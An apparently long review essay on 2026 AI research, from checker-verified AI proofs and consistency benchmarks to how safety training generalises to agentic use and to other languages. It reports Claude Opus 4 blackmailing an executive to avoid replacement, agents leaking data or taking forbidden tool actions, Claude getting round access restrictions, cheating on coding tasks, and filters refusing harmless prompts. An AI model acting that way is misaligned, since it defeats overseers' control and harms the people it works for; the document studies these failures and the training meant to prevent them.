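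The number theorist Persiflage (2026), in the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, does not know how much of Alpöge's success came from skill with AI and how much from better models and more computing power, "but surely some of both".

The VP ≠ VNP proofs seem to have needed less human help. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic says an internal research version of Claude found the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the Lean proof of about 73,000 lines, while staff helped improve the presentation. OpenAI's proof followed about four hours later. The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report in a Chinese science newspaper. The report also cites Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge, who said that the advance went far beyond mathematicians'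 previous techniques.

People don't yet understand the Riemann proof well. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has used several AI models to draft a 265-page guide for human readers, but it still relies on 13 statements that it does not fully prove. So far, the machine-checked version provides a valid deduction but not an explanation that satisfies a mathematician.

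### How training on regularities can lead to proofs

Pretraining rewards a model for text that resembles its training data, and a false proof can closely resemble a true one. Reinforcement learning with a proof checker gives full reward to any valid proof, even a clumsy one, and none to an elegant proof with one invalid step. The first premise of the argument, that training favours whatever earns reward, still holds.

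The checker is also useful once training is over, because it makes rare successes usable. Suppose a model has one chance in 10,000 of proving a theorem in a single attempt. If it makes 10,000 independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

With 50,000 attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is over 99%. Without a checker, somebody would have to find the valid proof among thousands of convincing failures. Many ideas fail in searches of this kind. One search ended with a paper of about 35 pages and a Lean proof, but all 650 ideas from its first round failed.

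Checking step by step helps even more. If a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, a single attempt at the whole proof has about one chance in 10^30 of succeeding. If the checker tests each step and the model redoes only the failed steps, the model needs about 200 single-step attempts. In the Tower of Hanoi tests, by contrast, one illegal move ruined the whole solution. The 200-attempt estimate assumes that the model knows which intermediate statements to prove. Finding those is often the hardest part of a proof, and a checker can't supply them.

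This weakens the argument's fourth premise, which holds that nothing the developer checked determines the output on unfamiliar inputs. A checker that runs while the model is in use can reject every invalid proof, however unfamiliar the problem. The checker only accepts or rejects proofs, so the model, or the person guiding it, has to write every step. This counts against the objection that the model deduces only together with the checker, and not alone. In the SimpleLogic experiment where a model named the next rule and a program applied it, by contrast, the program did some of the deducing.

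It also matters that people had chosen the Riemann hypothesis as a test in advance, because a company could otherwise try thousands of problems and publish only those that suited its model. Claude did not succeed the first time. In August 2026, Anthropic described how an earlier request to work on the hypothesis had led Claude to a different new result. Claude wrote up that result and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

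### New reasoning, or the same reasoning more often?

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning on checkable answers adds. Some think it only makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce occasionally. Others think it can create reasoning the model did not have before. In principle, one can test this by giving the model as it was before this training a very large number of tries at each problem. If it eventually solves everything the trained model solves, the training only changed how often the model uses that reasoning.

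In the letter puzzles of Ni and colleagues (2025), reinforcement learning could not teach a combination that the models had never got right, which supports the first view. In the number puzzles of Park and colleagues (2025), trained models found new forms of solution, which supports the second. *Select and Improve* (2026) falls between the two views, since training extended a skill only if the model had already seen some short combinations.

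These results conflict less than they seem to. A model that gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time solves the whole problem about once in a million tries (0.5^20). If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it solves the problem 36% of the time (0.95^20). The training has only made correct steps more frequent, but the model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before. So the dispute is partly about whether to count steps or whole problems.

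Disagreement remains over steps that a model never takes. Reinforcement learning can't reward what never happens, so a new kind of step has to come from other training data or from chance variation. Alpöge's account describes old tools in a new arrangement, which fits the idea that familiar steps can add up to new mathematics. It is hard to say whether chaining theta lifts in this way was itself a familiar step.

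### Right once and right every time

Williams suggests that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so the same models might "struggle to plan a wedding". *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study from the same month, tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, some with images. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

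The prompts come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change the names, order or layout but keep the same logic. Kelly and colleagues measured whether a model can solve a family at all and whether it solves it every time. These two measures can differ widely. A solver that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, has a 99.99% chance of at least one success in four tries, but about a 66% chance of getting all four right and about a 19% chance of getting 16 out of 16.

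For their consistency score, the researchers ran each model six times on each prompt. If *c* of the six answers were right, the prompt's score is

*c*(*c* − 1)(*c* − 2)(*c* − 3) / 360

This is the probability that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct. The researchers multiplied the scores of the four prompts in each family, then averaged over all 136 families. The result estimates how often a model would get all 16 runs right if it answered each of a family's four prompts four times. The measure is severe because a prompt scores 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four, so one mistake in 24 runs lowers a family's score from 1 to 1/3.

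The table gives percentages for some of the models. The last three columns are consistency scores for three of the four task groups; the other covers positions and space.

| | One try | All 16 runs | Mathematics and symbols | Reasoning and language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 96.0 | 83.7 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
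| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 92.5 | 88.9 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 83.7 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 62.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 | 46.5 | 17.2 | 4.1 |

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try but averaged 85.8% on the consistency score. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and more than 29 points behind on consistency. Refusals account for 4.4 points of that gap, because its provider's safety filters blocked some harmless prompts.

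Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail for lack of ability, because they nearly always solve a family at least once in 16 runs. This test is generous, since a model passes if it solves just one of the four prompts, and even Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, passes 98.8% of the time. But GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on single prompts rose only from 97.8% to 97.9% when it had four tries instead of one, so it got nearly all of its failed prompts wrong on every try. Averaged over all the models, about half of the lost consistency came from prompts that a model always got wrong, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

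The failure rates also don't apply to ordinary simple questions. The researchers kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, and chose the variants in a similar way. They wanted prompts on which a failure would look absurd. Most of the 18 models came out after this selection, so the researchers did not choose the prompts to make those models fail, but the prompts still test known weak spots.

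People might not do well on the consistency score either. Four people tried each original prompt, and the researchers kept it only if at least three succeeded. On the prompts they kept, people were right 90.8% of the time. If their errors were independent, people would be right on all 16 runs about 21% of the time. Human errors probably cluster on certain questions, which would raise that figure, but nobody tested people on the variants or more than once. The exam therefore provides good evidence that models are inconsistent, but none that they are less consistent than people.

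### What remains for text and logic

Most of the errors came from visual perception rather than deduction. A Claude model classified 73% of the wrong answers as perception errors, mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, and a Google model classified 72% that way. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% for consistency on families without images, compared with 64% to 89% on families with them.

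People did worst on logical deduction problems, which models almost always solved. Only two families in the final exam belong to this category, because the selection removed prompts that people found hard. The exam does not support the claim that models cannot deduce when problems are short and in plain text, but eight prompts are too few to show that they always can.

The good results on text depended on letting the models reason first. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6.2 Astra wrote an average of 14 tokens of reasoning instead of 204, and its consistency on mathematics and symbols fell from 98.3% to 57.2%. On vision it fell much less, from 90.2% to 83.7%. Averaged over the 18 models, extra reasoning improved logical deduction more than any other category, by nearly 30 points, though again on only two families. This agrees with the experiments on small networks, which followed a chain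 of rules much better when they wrote down each step.

Some older complaints about language models still apply to the errors that remain. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, as many models did with the altered riddles. Small models made 111 of the 132 errors in carrying out simple procedures on text. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different answer.

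In one family of problems about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, even though the researchers had checked that its logic matched the other three prompts. That variant accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong runs. Even one of the best available models may therefore solve one problem and fail the next one of the same form. In mathematics, a checker can catch such a failure before anyone relies on the answer, but most everyday questions have no checker.

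## Safety training on chats, tested on models that act

No program can check in general whether an AI system has behaved well, so developers rely on alignment fine-tuning and hope it carries over to situations the training examples don't cover. The move from chats to agentic settings, where models send emails, run code and fill in forms, is one of the largest departures from those examples.

A model that refuses a request in a chat may still carry it out with tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave each one to five open models both as a chat message and in a version with tools. A program checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as entering "skip_approval" where an approval ticket belonged. In chat, the models refused 44% to 76% of the requests. With tools, each model took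 a forbidden action on some of the requests it had refused in chat, from 10% of them for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the five, did so on 23%.

The versions with tools also specified which tools to use, so the wording may account for part of this gap. Command R rarely used tools at all, and every tool call it made on a harmful request was unsafe, so its low figure is less reassuring than it looks. Adding safety reminders to the instructions narrowed the gap for all five models but didn't close it for any of them.

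### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

The best-documented case involves Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Space Daily's *Claude tried to blackmail its testers in 96% of trials* (2026) describes the scenario, which Anthropic published in June 2025. Claude Opus 4 had access to an invented company's email system. It could learn from the emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In up to 96% of runs, it threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown. Models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI showed similar behavior.

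In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), a team at Anthropic, considered three explanations:

1. The safety training had accidentally encouraged this behavior.
2. The behavior was a side effect of other training, such as training for better capabilities.
3. The safety training did not cover such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They concluded that the gap in coverage was largely responsible, since almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. Pretraining text contains many stories about AIs that resist being switched off, and the scenario resembles the opening of one. A model without relevant safety training would tend to continue it the way those stories usually go. Anthropic said its later training "wasn't making it worse — but it also wasn't making it better" (quoted in Vermes, 2026, *Anthropic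 Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*).

A test that changed the AI's name supports this explanation. In a scenario where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI was called Claude than when it had a different name chosen at random. If the assistant in the safety training is always Claude, the examples fit both "Claude behaves well" and "any AI in this position should behave well", and the model seems to have learned something closer to the first. But it still misbehaved fairly often under the name Claude, so the name is only part of the explanation.

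Kutasov and colleagues also point out that misbehavior fell during further reinforcement learning, even in a model without their new training. This is evidence against safety training as the cause. It is weaker evidence against side effects of other training, because the experiment used only tasks meant to make the model harmless. The blackmail rate is better evidence on that point, since it was already over 60% in a model that had been through only pretraining and a light round of fine-tuning on general chats.

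*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stories and articles about AI caused the behavior by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models chose between a good and a bad action in written scenarios. A model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered the rate to 31%, and adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs had the largest effect, lowering it to 9%.

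So text about AI influences how a model predicts an AI will act. But random guessing would give 50% on these questions, so the first model chose the two actions almost equally often. Choosing between two written options is also very different from sending a threatening email. The study shows that pretraining can shape such choices, but not that science fiction was the main reason for Claude's blackmail.

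### Good behavior, with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude generate thousands of scenarios much like the test, in which an AI had a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 responses in which the AI behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Averaged over three test scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%.

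They then produced new responses by adding instructions to the prompt, such as to think carefully about ethics and be open about uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned from the responses alone. As before, every response showed good behavior, but more of them discussed the ethical reasons for it. Misbehavior fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of about 85 million tokens.

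Training on 3 million tokens of chats that looked quite different from the test lowered misbehavior as much as training on the 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling it. In these chats, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether to let automated defenses act more freely without human approval, because attacks are moving faster than staff can respond. Claude discusses the trade-offs, suggests ways to speed up approval and leaves the decision to the people responsible.

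| Fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehavior, average of three scenarios |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behavior | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behavior with more ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same approach, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice chats, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice chats without the final rewrite | 19% |

Normally, Claude rewrote each reply to match the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. The last row shows that the advice chats hardly helped without this step, so their topic was not what mattered.

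The effect of the rewriting is harder to identify. Kutasov and colleagues credit the ethical reasoning, but rewriting can also make a reply more careful or change its advice. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) isolated the effect of added text in a simpler test. They trained a small Qwen model to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box, then checked whether it did the same for other questions. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of these answers. When each example began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%.

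Explanations may well help a model generalise, but an improvement after adding them does not prove that their content was responsible. A neutral sentence, saying only that the question came from a larger set of problems, raised the figure to 62.5%, and the researchers could not explain why. In addition, the boxing sentence stated a rule without giving a reason for it.

### How training close to the test can hide a problem

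Anthropic used the blackmail scenario as a sample of a much larger class of situations in which an AI might harm people to protect itself or its goals. A low score is useful only if it helps predict the model's behavior in the rest of that class. Training on near-copies of the scenario makes the score a much weaker predictor, because the copies fit both the rule "do not harm people to protect your goals" and the rule "behave well when company emails reveal a plan to replace you". A model that learned either rule would get a low score, so the test can't distinguish them, just as the robins and oaks could not distinguish the form rule from the fact rule.

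Kutasov and colleagues compared the resulting models on an automated assessment covering a wider range of bad behavior. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice scored best overall, ahead of the models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of near-copies.

They report a similar pattern in released models. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test, and the model's blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received this training. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of experimental models, because Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways.

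These results complicate the argument that models become unreliable outside their training distribution. Training on the advice chats worked at least as well as training on the near-copies and generalized better, even though the advice chats were less similar to the test. A model's reliability depends on which rule it learns from the training data as well as on how far a prompt is from that data.

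Covering more situations may still not be enough. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that safe behavior is inherently harder to carry over to new tasks than ability is. Suppose a drone has to fly to a given point. If the point moves by a metre, the shortest route barely changes, but the safe route may switch to the other side of a restricted area. Mathematicians measure this kind of sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible value of

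change in the correct action / change in the task

The larger this constant is, the harder it usually is to work out the right action for a new task from known ones. Slutzky and colleagues proved, for a simple type of control system, that requiring safety can make the constant arbitrarily larger. They also trained a drone controller and a small Llama model to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on tasks seen in training, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks.

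The proof does not cover language models. The experiments trained the models to copy actions, so they do not show whether training on examples with good explanations would have the same difficulty.

### Documents about values

Anthropic also tried teaching values before any chat training. Kutasov and colleagues took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on generated documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of general chats. The resulting model's blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents. These figures are not comparable with the fall from 22% to 3%, because that experiment started from the finished Sonnet 4 and averaged results over three scenarios.

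Many of the stories just showed an AI handling a difficult conversation well, and none were about blackmail. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But even Claude Opus 4.5, released after this work began, gave different answers when asked what it thinks and when asked what Claude thinks. So the model may learn what its developer wants Claude to value without fully applying it to itself.

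In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show more directly how documents can affect what a model learns from examples. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained two copies of a Llama model on different documents. One set explained certain cheese preferences as a liking for affordable things, the other as a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats expressing those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable options in areas such as art and transport, while the second was more pro-American on political questions.

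The chats fit both values equally well, and the documents determined which one the model adopted. Using such documents is one way to address the argument's second premise, that many rules fit the same data.

Li and colleagues then trained models on documents about how an AI should regard its own replacement, followed by ordinary chats without tools. They tested the models in scenarios where a company's email agent could leak data or endanger an employee to avoid replacement. Misbehavior fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Chats with written reasoning but no documents lowered it to 48% and 14%, respectively. Documents alone also did much worse than the combination. With enough chats that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B's misbehavior fell close to zero without the documents, so for that model the documents mainly reduced the amount of fine-tuning needed.

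They also compared ways of writing the documents. Models trained on bare rules sometimes misused a safety rule to justify harm, and Qwen2.5-32B did so in 20% of cases. Explaining the values behind the rules lowered this rate to 2%, and adding more detailed rules lowered it to 12%. Both additions improved behavior overall.

### How easily examples override documents

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how robust such effects are in models with up to 110 billion parameters. The models had to assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter that ignores price, for example by favouring the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year. In the fine-tuning examples, the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the two choices later differed, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the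 time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples with ones where the right answer was the cheapest crew, not the one selected under the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, although in chats it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

Only 2% of the examples could plausibly have this effect because, after the change, "pick the cheapest crew" fitted all the examples, while "follow the charter" fitted only 98%. Documents can decide between rules that fit the examples equally well, but here they could not make the model keep a rule that some examples contradicted. This is a practical weakness because real training data contain mistakes and mixed signals.

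The documents also helped only partly with rules the examples never showed. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model without the charter documents. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

Later training can weaken the effect too. De la Fuente and Conmy found that harmless fine-tuning could erase the behavior models had learned from Li and colleagues' alignment chats, while leaving their other abilities intact. The behavior lasted better in models that had also received the document training.

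### Two results from OpenAI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a mostly negative result. The researchers used documents from Tice and colleagues that describe AIs facing a choice between good and bad actions. They trained one model the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens about AIs choosing well, and another on a similar amount about AIs choosing badly. A third model was trained on neither set. The researchers then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and similar subjects, but gave them no safety training.

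On multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, the models ranked as expected. On most chat tests, the two models trained on documents did about equally well. Both matched or beat the third, so documents about bad AIs did not make a model worse. The researchers suggest that reading about alignment at all may have mattered more than which choice the AIs in the documents made. In agentic tests for secret rule-breaking and for cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

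OpenAI had more success with rewards. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, wrote conversations that test traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks, each with its own criteria for a good reply. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the rest was standard. The resulting model did better than one trained only on standard data on 44 of 53 other tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. It did significantly worse on three. It was also less deceptive when using tools, although Jagadeesh and colleagues had not trained it to behave well with tools.

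To check whether the improvement came from overlap between the training topics and the tests, they trained another model in which the added 5% was entirely about health. It improved on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects. On coding tasks that could be passed only by cheating, its score for honest behavior rose from 0.14 to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Good behavior learned in one area had spread to others, as earlier work had found bad behavior can.

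Another model, trained on the original mixture of conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness, showed no significant improvement on a sample of the tests, so the rewards must have mattered, not just the subject matter. The model trained on the original mixture with the original rewards refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the standard model. But refusals do not explain its better results, because it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only prompts that neither model refused.

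It is debatable how far these tests are from the training data. Honest medical advice and honest coding look very different, but both may depend on a general tendency to be honest. Jagadeesh and colleagues see this as a possible reason the method works. If so, the training data's coverage should be measured by traits, such as honesty, as well as by topics.

### Do the results conflict?

Anthropic's documents greatly reduced blackmail, while OpenAI's made no clear difference in agentic tests. The experiments differed in several ways, though.

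| | What the model learned from | Training afterwards | Result when the model could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Documents on Claude's constitution, and stories | A small set of general chats | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |
| Li and colleagues | Documents explaining a set of values | Chats showing those values | Misbehavior fell to 5% and 7% |
| OpenAI | Documents about AIs choosing well | Reasoning, with no safety training | No significant difference on average |
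| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Rewards for good replies | None before the main tests | Improvement on most tests, including deception with tools |

The companies' results differ partly because they used different tests. Their results agree on the blackmail scenario, which both used. OpenAI counted its version as a chat test, and the model trained on documents about good AIs did better on it than the other two. OpenAI's agentic tests were partly about cheating, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards it.

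The later training probably mattered too. Li and colleagues found that documents worked far better when followed by chats showing the same values, and OpenAI deliberately left such training out. Baines and colleagues found that the documents had almost no effect when they replaced example answers with reinforcement learning and the model answered without written reasoning. OpenAI's documents were also about AIs in general, while most of the others were about the model's own intended values. No experiment has changed only one of these factors, so it is unclear which mattered most.

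Google's results are consistent with this. In June 2026, Google DeepMind reported training Gemini 3 Flash on single-turn advice chats much like Anthropic's. The model improved on every safety test in the study, including two that involved tools. Training on documents helped on most tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts. Early versions could list the intended values but didn't reliably act on them.

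Jagadeesh and colleagues trained their model only with rewards for good replies in varied and difficult situations, not with documents explaining the desired traits. Their result also shows that Anthropic's slogan, that a model must learn *why* good behavior makes sense, is too strong. Explanations seem to be one way to get a model to learn a broad rule instead of a narrow one.

The original scenarios are no longer much use for comparing new models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that four recent models took no harmful actions in 48 runs of the blackmail scenario and a related one on corporate espionage. It attributes this to the scenarios having been public long enough for developers' training to cover them. If so, these perfect scores have the same weakness as Sonnet 4.5's.

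Problems with tools have continued in other forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and getting around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. The company says the cases it found had minimal impact. These cases look more like attempts to finish a task by any means than like stories about AIs fighting for survival. Training that rewards success could produce that habit, so Kutasov and colleagues' preferred explanation for blackmail may not apply to these newer failures.

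## Safety training in English, prompts in other languages

A good translation changes only the form of a request, whereas giving a model tools also changes what it can do. A request for help with poisoning someone is as harmful in Yoruba as in English, so translating it can show whether a model learned to refuse requests that would cause harm or only those that resemble its English training examples.

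Researchers usually compare high-resource languages, which have plenty of text for training, with low-resource languages, which don't. The terms have little to do with the number of speakers. Tens of millions of people speak Yoruba, but it is a low-resource language.

For refusal or honesty learned in English to carry over, a model must understand the prompt in the other language and represent its meaning internally much as it would in English. The learned behavior must also depend on that shared representation and not on English wording. If a model refuses less often in another language, there are three possible explanations:

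1. It understands the language poorly.
2. It understands the request, but this does not trigger the safe behavior.
3. The test is faulty, because the translation changed the request or the scoring misjudged the reply.

Only the second is clearly a failure of safety training to generalise, and refusal rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Where the figures of 45% and 20% come from

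A claim still circulates that RLHF cut harmful outputs by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. The figures come from *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024), but Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, credits them to *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. That paper's main finding was that harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages.

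They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 before and after Meta's chat training, which included RLHF, on harmful requests in five high-resource and five low-resource languages. GPT-4 classified the replies as harmful, harmless or irrelevant. The harmful rate excludes irrelevant replies.

| | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful rate before chat training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Harmful rate after | 35.6% | 57.0% |
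| Relevant replies before | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Relevant replies after | 90.8% | 36.8% |

The harmful rate fell by 41.8 percentage points in high-resource languages (54% of the starting rate) and 23.4 points in low-resource ones (29%). The paper gives the first figure as 44.8, apparently the result of subtracting 35.6 from the low-resource starting rate of 80.4.

The chat model's replies in low-resource languages were irrelevant 63% of the time, which suggests that it often didn't understand the request. Multiplying the averages in the table shows that roughly 21% of all its replies in those languages were harmful, compared with 32% in high-resource languages. So the model was less safe in low-resource languages only if irrelevant replies are excluded.

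Shen and colleagues also trained the base model on safety data translated into all the test languages. Fine-tuning on example answers lowered the rate of harmful responses by 20.0 percentage points in high-resource languages and 9.8 in low-resource ones. RLHF lowered it by 11.4 points in high-resource languages and 2.4 in low-resource ones. One reason for the small drop in low-resource languages may be that the reward model picked the better reply only 49.4% of the time in those languages, no better than guessing.

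They attribute the problem to a lack of pretraining text in these languages. But when they started from a model with extra multilingual pretraining, the harmful rate fell by 2.4 points in both groups, so the extra text did not narrow the gap.

### West African languages

Faruna tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 with 14 harmful requests per language. The model refused about 90% of them in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Each request is about 7 percentage points, so the difference between Yoruba and Igala is about three requests.

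The benchmark also defines a score for lost refusals:

1 − (refusal rate in the language / refusal rate in English)

For Igala this gives 1 − 35/90, or 0.61. The paper reports 0.55, which is simply the difference between the two rates.

A faulty test could explain much of the gap. The English requests were blunt, while the others had a local cultural setting, so both the wording and the language changed. Faruna considers language the main factor but gives no refusal rates for English requests with the same settings. The scoring program recognised refusals by English phrases such as "I cannot", so it would usually have counted a refusal in Yoruba as compliance. The paper describes a harmful reply in each of the four languages, so the problem is real, but its size is uncertain.

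### Agreeing with users in 38 languages

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, avoided the difficulty of scoring free text. Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. For each prompt, the researchers wrote one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or declined, then calculated which the model found more probable. The score of a reply with *N* tokens was its average log-probability:

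*S* = (1/*N*) × Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Averaging keeps longer replies from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. The six models made 1.1 million choices, using 150 prompts on each of 33 topics in 38 languages. The table shows how often each model preferred to agree. The last column covers five languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are almost absent from the usual fine-tuning data.

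| | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M did about as well in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Their developers had designed them with many of these languages in mind, which suggests that coverage in training matters. But both did much worse in the languages that were almost absent from training.

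Shah and colleagues treat the higher rates as a failure of alignment, but poor understanding would also raise them. A model that understood neither reply would pick at random and choose the agreeing one about half the time, and in the last column four of the six models are within 8 points of 50%. Poor understanding would also explain why the gap was about as large for topics such as illegal activities as for entertainment. It explains less well why several models reached rates above 70% on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, unless something about the wording made the agreeing reply more probable.

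The researchers also found that some models agreed more in languages where the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits words into more pieces. This is a correlation, although they call it causal evidence. Models whose tokenizers split a language's words into fewer pieces have usually also had more training in that language, which could explain the difference.

### Looking for the English refusal signal

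Researchers have to look inside the model to distinguish poor understanding from a missing trigger. When a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers average these over harmful prompts and over harmless prompts, then subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is the direction in which activations shift when a prompt is harmful. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) proposed that if this direction represents a concept independent of language, a direction found in one language should affect refusals in others. The direction did affect refusals in languages where the models already refused reliably.

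Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English direction remained in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and calculated

retained share = (*r*_English · *r*_other) / (*r*_English · *r*_English)

The share is 100% if harmfulness shifts the activations equally far along the English direction in both languages, and zero if the shift in the other language is unrelated to that direction. The measured share was below 10% in nearly every case, and often slightly negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

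Oppong and colleagues think the models understand the prompts but don't connect them to refusal. They point out that literal translations and versions adapted to local culture produced almost identical shifts. But they measured both shifts relative to the same harmless prompts, which makes the shifts look more alike. Native speakers who read the replies found weak understanding in several languages, along with repetition and corrupted Amharic script. The best support for their explanation is a single example, in which Mistral complied with a harmful request in fluent Swahili.

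The researchers say the link between weak signals and missing refusals is correlational, because they did not change the signal to see whether refusals changed. They also acknowledge that splitting words into many tokens may have distorted the measurements.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages, using 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each language. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages.

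The researchers then scored each prompt by how far its activations lay along a direction found in ten high-resource languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, even in many cases where the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores overall. In a made-up example, a model refuses when the score exceeds 5. Harmful prompts average 8 in English and 4 in Khmer, while harmless prompts average 2 in English and 0 in Khmer. The model can distinguish the two kinds in both languages but will usually refuse only in English.

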